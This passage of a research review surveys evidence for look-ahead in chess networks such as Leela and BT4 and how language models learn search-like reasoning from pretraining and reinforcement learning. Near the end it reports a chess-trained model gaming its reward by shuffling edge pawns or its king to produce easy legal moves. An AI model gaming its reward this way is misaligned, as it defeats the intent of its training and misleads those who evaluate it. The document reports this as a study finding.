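Sacrifices are also more common in the selected puzzles. The opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move in 83 percent of them, as when the pawn takes the knight on g6, compared with 47 percent of the unfiltered puzzles. Jenner and colleagues found that nearly all the effects were much weaker when the first two moves had different targets. For L12H12, the result reversed, and the single weight from the third move's target mattered less than the other 4,095 together. The averages above therefore mainly describe how the network handles a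 piece that the opponent immediately captures.

### Longer lines and different patterns

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) divides the puzzles more finely. It gives each puzzle a code that numbers the moves' target squares in order of first appearance. The knight puzzle is 112, because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on a new square, h4. A line whose three moves land on three different squares is 123. In 11223, the player loses a piece on the first square and another on the second, then moves to a third.

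In most groups of five-move puzzles, patching the target square of the fifth move lowered the odds of the correct first move. The size of the effect varied widely, depending mainly on the pattern formed by the last three moves, which Cruz labels with letters.

| Pattern | What happens on the board | Effect of patching the last target |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The opponent moves to the square the player has just moved to, and the player then moves elsewhere | Strongest |
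| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The player moves to the square the opponent has just moved to | Weakest |

The third move showed the same order in three-move puzzles, but the seventh move showed it only partly. Cruz infers that the network uses similar mechanisms at different points in a line instead of a separate rule for each distance. L12H12 follows roughly the same pattern, carrying information from the fifth move's target square, and sometimes the seventh's, back to the first move's. Exceptions include a group of five-move puzzles in which it uses the third move's target where the pattern predicts the fifth's.

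Cruz tested the seventh move, which is the player's fourth and comes six moves after the one the network is choosing, on about 2,200 longer puzzles. These were chosen by looser criteria because so few were available. Patching the seventh move's target square had a small effect in most groups. In the one group for which Cruz reports a probe in detail, the probe found that square only slightly more often than a probe on a random network did. The claim that Leela looks up to seven moves ahead therefore has only weak support for the seventh move.

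BT4's results give a rough idea of how performance changes with the length of the mate. Lin and colleagues report that, without search, it solved 97.0 percent of mates in two, 89.0 percent of mates in three, 77.6 percent of mates in four and 70.7 percent of mates in five. Counting both players' moves, a mate in four takes seven moves and a mate in five takes nine, so accuracy does not drop suddenly beyond the seventh move. But BT4 is a stronger network than the one Cruz studied, and it may find the first move of a long mate without representing the last.

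Patching the target squares of the opponent's moves had little direct effect in any group where they could be separated from the player's. But in five-move puzzles with five different target squares, a probe could read the opponent's moves quite accurately, although it read the fourth move less accurately than the player's fifth. The network seems to contain information about the opponent's moves, but if it uses this information, patching one square doesn't reveal it.

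The mechanism also changes with the type of position. L12H12 matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, in the same layer, matters more when it doesn't. In three-move puzzles with the codes 122 and 123, no single head had a strong effect, which may mean that the network relies on many heads there or that it looks ahead less. An ordinary search program would apply the same procedure to all these positions. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

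### Two lines at once

To test whether the network follows more than one line, Cruz looked for positions in which it gives each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent. Each move had to lead to a clear reply and a clear third move, and the first and third moves of both lines had to land on four different squares. Cruz also excluded lines ending in mate. Of about four million Lichess puzzles, 609 qualified.

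With the lines labeled A and B, patching the target of B's third move often made the network more likely to choose A's first move, and vice versa. This is good evidence that the network represents something about both lines at once. L12H12 appeared to carry information back along each line with little exchange between them. Lin and colleagues found a similar separation in BT4, where the 100 most influential features for the two leading moves overlapped by only about 7 percent.

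These results show less about whether the network compares the lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to one, so anything that weakens B's first move automatically strengthens A's. Suppose each move has a probability of 50 percent, and patching B's third move lowers the score of B's first move by 0.5. The probability of A's first move then rises to

1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 62 percent,

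even if nothing inside the network ever compared A with B. Two independent calculations, each scoring its own first move, would produce this result. The effects were also small, and the four groups that Cruz reports in detail contain between 36 and 111 puzzles each.

An unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan comes closer to showing that the network compares moves. In each position, the player could start a mating attack with either of two moves. When the researchers interfered with one of them, the network still estimated that the player was winning. When they interfered with both, the estimate fell by more than the two separate effects added together. An evaluation that takes the better of two options would behave this way, because losing one winning move doesn't lower the evaluation while another remains. The team tried this on only a few positions and didn't find an easy way to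 collect enough for a proper experiment.

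## Whether Leela's look-ahead is search or pattern recognition

The experiments on Leela show that its choice of a first move depends on information stored at the squares of later moves. A reader of Jenner and colleagues' online summary objected that a network with no look-ahead would give the same results if it had learned patterns that span several moves.

### A pattern that includes later moves

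In the reader's account, a network could learn the knight sacrifice on g6 in stages. It first learns that the move is often right when Black's king is on h8, a white queen or bishop covers g8, and a white rook or queen can reach the h-file. The sacrifice sometimes fails in these positions, and with more examples the network learns the exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4.

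A network that relied on patterns would still have to process information about h4, because the pattern fails if the rook can't land there safely. Disturbing h4 would therefore lower the score of the knight move, just as it does in the patching experiments. The reader concluded that these methods cannot separate the two explanations even in principle, since they show that the network has the information, but not how it got it. New cases should reveal the difference, because a network that played through the moves would find the bishop's block even if its training games had never contained one, whereas a network that relied on patterns would need examples.

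Jenner replied that the two explanations lie on a continuum. A network might learn the g6 pattern for those exact squares, or a version that also works on the mirrored board. It might learn more broadly that a pawn on h7 doesn't really protect g6 when capturing would expose the king. That rule would also cover sacrifices by other pieces. Each more general version covers more unfamiliar positions, and the most general is a procedure that works on any board. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing attention heads that work similarly in many kinds of position. The reader accepted that Leela has general circuits that work out which squares a piece can reach, but doubted that it could combine them to find a tactic missing from its training data.

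A pattern that checks whether the rook will be able to give mate on h4 is already close to look-ahead, so the dispute is mostly about generality. The best evidence on generality is that Mészáros and colleagues' network scored well on puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces, but the tactics in those puzzles may not have been new.

As a cleaner test, the reader proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced mate, while leaving one tactical theme out of the mate examples. A network that looks ahead could still predict mates with that theme by following its own recommended moves. Jenner expected that if the theme was narrow, a network would pass even without looking ahead, because the two predictions would share most of the network. A success would therefore not settle the question.

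### A test on composed problems

The reader later ran a different test, which compared Leela's choice of move with its estimate of the chance of winning. If Leela chooses the first move of a mating line because it has found the mate, the estimate should be high, but it could stay low if Leela only recognises that the move looks right.

The test positions came from the website of a German association for chess composition. Composers usually design these problems to be hard to solve by guessing, so they look unlike positions from games. Of 193,704 problems, 54,424 followed the normal rules and had a solution that Stockfish confirmed. In many of these, White had such a large advantage that several moves won, so the test used only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move. These included 1,274 mates in fewer than ten moves.

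Leela chose the right first move in just over half of the 1,895 mate problems. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40 percent for the mates it solved, regardless of their length, and about 30 percent for those it missed. It solved longer mates more often than shorter ones. Even among the solved problems, its average estimate fell to zero when White was far behind in material, although White was winning in every problem. A program that had found a forced mate would report a certain win regardless of material.

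The result for longer mates is weak evidence. The reader suggested that shorter problems have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves for interesting ideas. If so, the comparison measures how natural the first move looks more than how much calculation it requires. Lin and colleagues found the opposite trend in mates from real games, where the larger network BT4 solved fewer of the longer ones.

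Jenner replied that Leela may solve many of the composed problems by luck, because the first move looks natural for reasons unrelated to the mate. The original study had guarded against this by discarding puzzles that a tiny network could solve. Jenner predicted that patching would have smaller effects on the composed problems, that the tiny network would give their first moves a fair probability, and that Leela would often go wrong later in the line. The reader had considered a similar filter but expected critics to say that it selected positions transformers are bad at.

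By the end, their views were fairly close. The reader conceded that the results also fit a mixture in which Leela relies mostly on pattern recognition and look-ahead occasionally helps. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength. But the reader still held that the test ruled out calculation as a substantial part of Leela's puzzle-solving, which Jenner considered too strong a conclusion from one unusual set of problems. The reader also thought that a network learning to search should reach a turning point in training, after which a compact procedure replaces much of its stored knowledge. Jenner agreed that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but didn't see why training should have such a turning point.

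### Answers found and then dropped

The composed-problem test assumes that Leela's outputs reflect what its layers have computed, but Sandmann and colleagues found many puzzles in which the outputs don't. The team again ran the network as if its later layers added nothing, a technique called the logit lens, to see which move it would choose after each layer.

The team calls a puzzle "forgotten" if the correct first move is Leela's top choice at some earlier layer but not at the end. They filtered about 900,000 Lichess puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had done. They also required Leela to assign more than 50 percent probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves were on the board, to ensure that it could find the continuation. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles, and a similar filter left 23,601 solved puzzles.

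In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate by capturing on f1 with the queen. Leela instead retreats the queen to c8, after which Stockfish rates Black almost five pawns behind.

| Layer | Queen takes on f1 (%) | Queen to c8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the first) | 45.7 | 0.0 |
| 11 | 60.3 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 88.3 | 0.1 |
| 13 | 30.6 | 2.4 |
| 14 (the last) | 5.8 | 37.0 |

The first layer gives the winning move 46 percent, too early for the network to have worked out a line of play. The other moves it rates highly are also queen captures. An early top choice can therefore reflect a simple bias towards captures and checks. The jump from 60 to 88 percent is more suggestive of look-ahead, because it happens in layer 12, where the attention head L12H12 carries information from the third move's target square back to the first move's. When the team cut that one connection, the final probability of the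 winning move fell from 5.8 to 1.0 percent.

They then repeated the earlier look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. In 85.9 percent of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for patching, disturbing the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95 percent of the same disturbances on random squares. A probe identified the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Leela's look-ahead therefore seems to work in most of these puzzles, although the future move is somewhat harder for the probe to identify.

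To show that look-ahead produced the answer in the earlier layers, the team took 2,068 puzzles that showed this patching effect and in which the model still ranked the correct move first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 connection removed the correct move from first place in 29.9 percent of them, while cutting the head's other 4,095 connections did so in 9.8 percent. When the team also cut the matching connection in a second head, the figure rose to 44.4 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for a control. These figures are minimums because the information can take other routes. Still, the claim that look-ahead computed the dropped solution has direct support in fewer than half of these puzzles.

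### A preference for safe moves

In 98.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the solution begins with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent Leela plays a quiet move instead. To find out what the late layers prefer, Sandmann and colleagues used scores that an old version of Stockfish gives to features such as king safety. For each legal move m, they calculated the change Δcₘ in one of these scores, then averaged the changes using the move probabilities π_ℓ(m) from layer ℓ:

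Δc_ℓ = Σₘ π_ℓ(m) Δcₘ.

If a layer gives 60 percent probability to a move that improves the safety of the player's king by 20 centipawns and 40 percent to one that reduces it by 10, the layer's preference for king safety is 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 centipawns. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Late layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's king and reduce the opponent's threats.

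The team tested whether this shift causes Leela to drop correct answers. They found a direction in the activations that strengthens the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats, and pushed the activations the opposite way after layer 13. On 10,000 general puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The change also recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, which were not used to choose this setting.

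This is good evidence that a late preference for safety contributes to the errors, but it doesn't show that every recovered answer came from look-ahead. Puzzles usually reward forcing moves, so making a network more aggressive should raise its score even if no layer had found the solution. With the same change, Leela also solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that it had not solved at any layer. Sandmann and colleagues checked whether their directions simply favoured captures, checks and sacrifices. That preference explained part of the benefit, but the direction for the opponent's threats helped more than the preference alone would predict.

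Leela's training targets do not seem to have caused these errors. On the forgotten puzzles, the tree search used in training gave the correct move 93.1 percent of its visits on average, so training on these positions would have rewarded the solution. The last layer is also useful in most positions. Without it, Leela would choose the right move in only 76.7 percent of the puzzles it normally solves. The preference for safety therefore seems to help in ordinary play but carry over to positions where it fails. In normal use, tree search corrects most of these errors, solving 78.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles with a budget of 32 positions and 99.1 percent with 2,048.

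### From mechanism to behaviour

A bad move is weak evidence that a network did not look ahead. Ruoss and colleagues' network lost games through blunders that looking one or two moves ahead would have exposed, but it may have represented the refutation and given it too little weight. Finding a look-ahead mechanism also isn't enough to predict a network's move, because later layers may override it.

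The forgotten puzzles do not rule out pattern recognition. Sandmann and colleagues used the same kinds of patching, attention and probe tests as the original study, and a preference for safety could override a recognised pattern just as it could override a calculated line.

They do, however, change how to read Leela's low winning chances on the composed problems. In Sandmann and colleagues' data, Leela's average estimated chance of winning was 63.0 percent on solved puzzles and 21.6 percent on forgotten ones, even though most of the forgotten puzzles show signs of look-ahead. After someone plays the correct first move, the estimate for forgotten puzzles rises to 75.6 percent. The team found that the estimate V for a position s is close to an average over the moves that Leela itself might play:

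V(s) ≈ Σₘ π(m) V(s after m).

In the forgotten puzzles, the correct move has an average probability of 16.9 percent and leads to positions with an estimated winning chance of about 76 percent. When each move's winning chance is weighted by its probability, the correct move contributes 12.8 percentage points and all other moves together contribute 10.2. The total, 23.0 percent, is close to Leela's direct estimate.

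A low estimate may therefore mean only that Leela is unlikely to play the winning move. Suppose Leela gives that move 45 percent, enough to make it the top choice, and rates the resulting position as an 85 percent win. If every other move loses, the formula gives 38 percent, about what the reader found for solved mates. The composed problems are weaker evidence against look-ahead than they first appeared, but they show that Leela's final outputs rarely treated those mates as certain wins.

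### A missed mate in one

To look for the causes of an error in BT4, Lin and colleagues used the simpler features with which they had approximated its layers. The replacement for each layer's feed-forward network has 16,384 features, of which only 30 can be active on a square. If x is the input at that square, the replacement computes

z = Top₃₀(Wx + b), ŷ = Dz + c,

where Top₃₀ keeps the 30 largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ŷ approximates the original output. W, D, b and c are learned. A similar replacement for attention also records which square supplied the information. This method is called sparse decomposition.

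The team labelled features by looking at the squares that activate them most and checked some labels with explicit rules. A feature for enemy knights matched its rule every time, while one for squares where the player's queen or rook could give mate matched in 64.5 percent of cases. The replacements capture at least 60 percent of the variation in each original output, so they may miss important parts of the computation.

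In the position the researchers studied most closely, White can mate in one move by capturing the h7 pawn with the queen, which would be protected by a bishop on d3. BT4 gives this move a probability of 28.8 percent, slightly below the 35.8 percent it gives to capturing a knight on g7 with a pawn. Another queen capture gets 26.1 percent. The researchers changed individual features, and in one case the board itself, to see what influenced the probability of the mating move.

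| Change | Probability of the mating move (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| Cut the links from the bishop's square to h7 in three features | 23.4 |
| Reverse the output of those three features | 0.7 |
| Mark h7 as covered by Black's rook | 9.3 |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7 |
| Keep the pawn but remove the feature that detects it | 90.6 |

The bishop's support and the rook's coverage both affect whether the queen move is mate, so BT4 uses relevant facts. The g2 pawn doesn't affect this, so a procedure that played the queen move and checked Black's legal replies would find mate with or without the pawn. In this position, BT4 must be weighing signs of a mate against other considerations.

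Lin and colleagues attribute the error to BT4 giving too much weight to defence. When they removed the pawn feature, a feature related to whether the queen on h3 is protected weakened, and BT4 favoured moving the queen. The smaller network showed a similar preference for safety. BT4 may also have represented the mate but given it too little weight, whereas a search that applied the rules of chess would always find a mate in one.

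### Separate pathways for different moves

To measure the small overlap between the features behind BT4's two leading moves, Lin and colleagues took the 100 most influential features for each move, A and B, and divided the number that the two sets share by the number in either set:

O = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The two moves share about 13 features on average, an overlap of 7.05 percent. The overlap was 1.63 percent when BT4 clearly preferred one move and 13.7 percent when both moves started from the same square. Two random sets of features would overlap by only 0.17 percent.

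The pathways also had little influence on each other. In positions where BT4 clearly preferred one move, removing a feature changed later features on the same pathway by an average of 67.1 percent, but those on the other move's pathway by only 1.8 percent. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning.

Leela scores each move from the squares where the piece starts and lands, so even a network that judged moves by pattern alone would need largely separate pathways for different moves. The pathways would amount to search only if each score reflected where that move leads. The weak influence between pathways doesn't rule out search, because a network could evaluate several lines independently and choose the best at the end, much as path-merging does in a small graph.

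The test that marked h7 as covered by the rook comes closest to showing whether BT4's scores reflect later moves. The change affected a possible reply to the queen's capture, and BT4's score for that capture fell. But the squares a rook covers are also part of the current position, and the reply is only one move away. A stronger test would change how BT4 represents the outcome of a longer sequence of moves.

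Jenner also described a procedure that would fall short of search, in which a network follows one promising line and, if that line looks bad, falls back on a move that seems safe without examining where it leads. Jenner suspects that Leela sometimes compares several lines, but neither the original study nor Cruz's work on two lines at once showed this.

Unlike Leela, the recurrent Sokoban networks that Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. studied had no record of a search to imitate. They learned to plan by reinforcement learning. The evidence for their plans is also more direct. Researchers could redirect the boxes by editing a plan, whereas the Leela experiments mostly make the network less likely to choose a move it already favors. Researchers can also watch a recurrent network revise its plan from step to step, which Leela's single pass does not allow. Even so, researchers have not settled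 whether the Sokoban networks compare alternatives.

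## Search-like text on the web and what it teaches

Searchformer and Leela learned from records that programs made by searching. In pretraining, a general language model learns to predict the next token of text that people mostly wrote for other people. Much of this text gives only the result of someone's thinking, but some also describes the attempts that failed. With enough text that includes failed attempts, language models could learn to search without anyone preparing search traces for them.

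### What published solutions leave out

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, give a mathematical form to the Stream of Search team's view that most text omits the process behind a result. A published solution to a question q consists of steps s and an answer a. For an easy problem, such as one in school algebra, the author writes the steps in the order that produces the answer, and a model that imitates them learns the real procedure. For a hard problem, the author first has a series of thoughts z₁ to z_K that never reach the page:

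q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s, a).

The probability of the published solution therefore depends on all the unwritten thinking that could have led to it:

p(s, a | q) ∝ ∫ p(s, a | z, q) p(z | q) dz.

Training only on q, s and a leaves out z, so the model must predict the first step of a solution without the exploration that led to it.

Xiang and colleagues use the example of the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. A line turns about one point of a finite set until it meets another point, which becomes the new pivot, and the process repeats forever. Contestants had to decide whether some starting point and line would make every point a pivot infinitely often. The proof takes only a few sentences. It starts with a line that divides the points roughly in half, but the reason for this choice becomes clear only at the end. Most contestants tried standard tools that didn't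 work, and only a handful of more than 600 solved the problem. Xiang and colleagues note that the solution is widely available online, with little or no discussion of why the usual approaches fail.

This account of polished proofs is convincing, but one Olympiad problem and a general remark about textbooks don't show what the web contains. The missing exploration matters more for learning to write out a search than for learning to look ahead internally. A model could predict the opening step of a proof better if it represented the later steps, so training on text without exploration might even reward look-ahead. However, a forward pass has too few layers to repeat hours of trial and error.

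### Where failed attempts survive

Other kinds of text include failed attempts. In a debugging thread on a programming forum, someone proposes a fix, reports that the program still crashes and tries another. A teacher's correction shows a pupil's wrong step beside the right one. Program logs can also record failed attempts, although a chess engine's log usually gives its preferred line and score at each depth and omits most of the positions it examined.

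Annotated chess games come closest to search as defined here. An annotator may give a tempting move that the player rejected, the reply that refutes it and a verdict on the resulting position. The text then contains two possible continuations and a comparison between them. In a debugging thread, by contrast, the computer supplies the result of each attempt, so a model could learn how to respond to a failure without necessarily learning to predict one.

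Few studies have measured how often such passages occur. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two collections of mathematical text for pretraining. They had a language model count four problem-solving habits in each document, and found that backtracking and verification were infrequent even in mathematical text. The sample doesn't cover programming forums or chess commentary, where the rates could be quite different.

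A low rate can still mean many examples. If one document in a thousand showed someone backtracking, a collection of a billion documents would contain a million examples, twice the number of traces the Stream of Search model trained on. But those examples would cover thousands of subjects and follow no common format, so a model might learn less from each.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

Gandhi and colleagues made these counts to explain why reinforcement learning improved one pretrained model more than another. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which have three billion parameters each, on the number puzzle Countdown, rewarding correct answers. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 percent.

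The researchers looked for four habits in the models' answers:

- **Verification:** checking an intermediate result.
- **Backtracking:** dropping an approach that isn't working.
- **Subgoal setting:** breaking a problem into smaller steps.
- **Backward chaining:** working back from the target.

Verification and backtracking provide much of what a written search needs. Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed more of them than the smaller Llama but still rarely backtracked.

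The starting rate matters because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does in successful attempts. With 256 puzzles per step, four attempts at each and 250 steps, a model makes 256,000 attempts during training. If it backtracks in one attempt out of ten, about 25,600 attempts will include backtracking. If it backtracks in one out of 100,000, only two or three will, and those may not succeed.

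Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the habits caused the improvement by fine-tuning Llama on different texts and then repeating the reinforcement learning. They generated the Countdown examples by instructing Claude 3.5 Sonnet to use particular habits. Each set had 1,000 training examples.

| Llama's extra training | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of matching length | About 30–35% |
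| Countdown examples with all four habits | Comparable to Qwen |
| The same habits, but only wrong answers | Same as with correct answers |
| Mathematical web text rewritten to show the habits | Comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical web text with few of the habits | Limited improvement |

The placeholder result means extra tokens alone were not enough. The wrong-answer result means Llama did not need examples of successful searches. The wrong-answer examples differ from the swapped maze traces, though, because a failed attempt at a Countdown puzzle still uses that puzzle's numbers and can contain correct arithmetic. From such an attempt, the model could learn to try an operation, compare the result with the target and try another.

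The experiment with web text comes closest to testing what pretraining teaches. Gandhi and colleagues divided OpenWebMath documents by whether they contained the habits, and built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each. Llama trained on versions of these documents that a larger Qwen model had rewritten as a question, a first-person train of thought and an answer. For the set rich in the habits, the researchers also instructed Qwen to include them in the train of thought. The result is good evidence that a modest amount of suitable text outside Countdown can prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence about the web itself, since the rewriting may have made scattered signs of backtracking much more explicit.

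Text can teach a model to search, or merely give it habits that later training turns into a search. The Stream of Search model learned to search from text, since it could already do so before any reinforcement learning. Llama is closer to the second case. A thousand examples with wrong answers could hardly have taught it which operations were promising, but they made it try several, and reinforcement learning then rewarded the attempts in which this worked. When the examples included all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened the other two.

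Qwen's written search also changed during training. Early on, it wrote out its checks, noting for example that a product was too high. Later it often wrote one attempted solution after another until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. It was still searching in writing, but it now compared each attempt with the target inside the forward pass. Counting only explicit remarks would therefore make it look as if the model was checking less.

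*First Try Matters* (2025) varied the amount of reflection in fine-tuning data. It cut off long reasoning texts after one to six reflections, had a model finish each text coherently, and kept the total number of training tokens equal. Models trained on texts with more reflections were more accurate, but those trained on six reflections also wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per answer than those trained on one. Higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the models used the reflections to catch errors, since the same training could also have improved their first attempts.

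### Reflection during pretraining

If a model needs suitable habits before reinforcement learning, some of those habits should already be present after pretraining. Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), using 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open family of models, saved at different points in pretraining. The researchers gave each checkpoint a problem and a line of reasoning with a planted error that led to a wrong answer, then added the word "Wait," and let the model continue. In a second test, they used the model's own faulty reasoning.

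The six problem sets covered mathematics, program code, logic and general knowledge, giving 240 combinations of a checkpoint and a problem set. The model recovered at least once from a planted error in 231 of them, and at least once from an error of its own in 154. One success is a low bar, because most sets contained hundreds or thousands of planted errors. The trend is more informative. As pretraining computation increased, models pointed out planted errors explicitly more often, and their accuracy after those errors rose with the logarithm of computation, with an average correlation of 0.76. Even a seven-billion-parameter model trained on 198 billion tokens, a small amount by current standards, showed the behaviour in several subjects.

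Essential AI varied the prompt to find out what "Wait," contributes. It found that accuracy followed the formula

accuracy = e × B + (1 − e) × A,

where e is how often the model explicitly notes an error after "Wait,". B is its accuracy when the prompt includes an admission of a mistake, and A is its accuracy without any prompt when it doesn't mention an error. If e is 50 percent, B is 60 percent and A is 20 percent, accuracy is 40 percent. The word therefore helps by making the model acknowledge an error, and models did this more often as pretraining went on.

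The evidence for self-correction is weaker. On the models' own errors, the rate of explicit reflection rose with pretraining on every problem set, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.88. The correlations for accuracy were lower, from 0.09 to 0.69, so the models often got better at detecting errors without getting much better at fixing them. Search also requires more than finding one error and redoing a step. The experimenters chose when the models reconsidered, whereas a model searching by itself has to detect when a branch has failed. Essential AI was surprised to find so much reflection in models trained on ordinary web text, and did not establish which parts of the text cause it.

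In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) studied simpler tasks. They estimated which documents in 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data most influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The answer to each factual question depended mostly on its own set of documents. For three kinds of simple mathematical problem, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on the answers to other problems of the same kind. These documents often showed how to get a solution with a formula or code.

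So pretraining can teach a procedure that applies to new numbers, even if the source text includes no failures. But applying a formula that always works requires no search. The web also contains many descriptions and implementations of search algorithms, which might similarly teach a model how to search, but the tasks that Ruis and colleagues studied don't test this. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a related benefit from artificial data. Models trained first on abstract, structured sequences learned more from later training on language, code and mathematics. General skill at following procedures may therefore come partly from data that doesn't resemble a person solving a problem.

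### How language models play chess

The web has an unusually large amount of chess text, including game records, commentary, puzzles and engine analysis. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, was an early sign of what a model could learn from this text in pretraining. Ruoss and colleagues list it with a rating of 1755 against bots on Lichess and 66.5 percent of puzzles solved. It gave the next move directly, without written reasoning, as models trained only on game transcripts do.

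Many later models did worse in a different kind of test. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play against an opponent that moved at random. The models got no record of earlier moves but could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves. Fifteen models trained to reason at length won 45.4 percent of their games on average, while 29 other models won 0.7 percent. Most of the losses among those 29 came from failing to follow the instructions, such as not giving a valid move. GPT-4o usually avoided such failures but still drew 90 percent of its games against the random player. OpenAI's o3, at a low reasoning setting, won 90 percent of its games and earned a rating of about 758 against a chess engine.

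The 2023 and 2025 ratings use different scales, and a game record looks much more like pretraining text than a conversation about a board does, so the thousand-point gap between the ratings does not measure a decline in language models' play. An April 2026 leaderboard that Doroshenko (2026) quotes in *AI Benchmark Digest* ranks models separately for continuing a game and for reasoning about it. The top model was rated 1810 for continuation and 1869 for reasoning, so direct continuation was still competitive with written reasoning.

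In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) tested three general models at a high reasoning setting and their own chess model, Queen. Each model played 32 games against engines and received 1,000 tactical puzzles, for which it had to write its move and the moves it expected to come next. They counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least ten percentage points compared with Stockfish's choice.

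| Model | Rating | First move not a mistake (%) | No mistake in whole line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2697 | 91.6 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5 | 66.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5 | 35.6 |

The ratings use the Lichess scale, on which the median grandmaster is rated 2730. Kolasani and colleagues' uncertainty formula gives a margin of at least 120 points either way for 32 games, so the order of Gemini and Sol is uncertain. Still, general language models in late 2026 clearly play much better than a casual player.

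The last column measures more than the usual puzzle score, because the model had to write the whole line in advance. Gemini and Sol did this without a mistake about two-thirds of the time. They wrote long reasoning texts first, so written search is a plausible explanation, but the scores don't show how much of the solution they worked out in that text.

### A chess model with Leela inside

Queen gets its chess knowledge from a Leela network, which it joins to a small language model. Extra attention layers let the language model read Leela's activations as it writes. In an early version, replacing Leela with a written description of the board lowered the rating from 1782 to 514, the same rating as a model that lost all its games.

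Bhaskar and colleagues then trained Queen on text made by a kind of search:

1. The model writes an explanation of a position, including three promising moves.
2. It writes another explanation for the position after each of those moves.
3. A second language model combines these into a new explanation of the original position, which gives the best move and the problems with the others.
4. Stockfish helps to filter out explanations that lead to worse moves, and the model trains on the rest.

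Seven rounds raised Queen's rating from 1782 to 2697. Bhaskar and colleagues attribute this to better implicit search and look-ahead. This is plausible because the training text compares several futures. But Queen remained weaker than the Leela network whose output it reads, so the rounds could have mainly improved its use of that output.

The puzzle results give some support to this second explanation. When Queen's first move was sound, its whole line was free of mistakes 75 percent of the time (68.8 / 91.6), compared with 81 percent for Gemini and 79 percent for Sol. Queen's advantage was in choosing the first move, where Leela's evaluation helps most, rather than in working out what followed. The comparison isn't exact, because Queen found sound first moves in some puzzles where the others didn't, and the lines in those puzzles may be harder.

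Bhaskar and colleagues also checked whether Queen just repeats Leela's choice. In 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, it chose a different move from Leela 53.8 percent of the time. But a model that read Leela's evaluation imperfectly would also often differ from Leela in these positions, because several moves are almost equally good.

### What kind of chess text helps

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compares search-like text directly with simpler records. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 15-million-token mixtures of chess data, then applied reinforcement learning. They scored legal moves by rank, from 1 for the best to 0 for the worst. With 31 legal moves, the tenth best would score (31 − 10) / 30 = 0.70, and random legal moves would average 0.50.

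| Main addition to the training data | Legal moves after reinforcement learning (%) | Average rank of legal moves |
|---|---|---|
| Successful answers from another language model | 73 | 0.60 |
| Written-out tree search with engine values | 67 | 0.53 |
| Answers to factual questions about the board | 72 | 0.54 |
| Explanations of an engine's line | 71 | 0.54 |
| Best line of four to six moves | 85 | 0.63 |
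| Best move only | 93 | 0.71 |

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* found that training on the written-out searches did more harm than good, even though they were the study's most explicit record of planning. They contained alternative moves, the opponent's replies, values for the resulting positions and a choice by minimax. The model trained on them chose legal moves that were barely better than random. Often it had learned to push an edge pawn or shuffle its king or rook, an easy way to produce a legal move and earn some reward. The model trained on best lines did this even more often in these small runs, so the exact ranking of the datasets may not be reliable.

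The researchers think that the searches contained too little chess per token. They trained a smaller model on each dataset and counted the tokens it could predict with more than 99.5 percent confidence. These tokens, mostly stock phrases, made up 71 percent of the written searches, compared with 29 percent of the best moves and 24 percent of the best lines. Another difficulty is that each search step requires an accurate evaluation of a chess position, whereas in Countdown a model can check a branch by simple arithmetic. A chess model that can't yet evaluate positions can copy the form of a search, but the values in it will be wrong.

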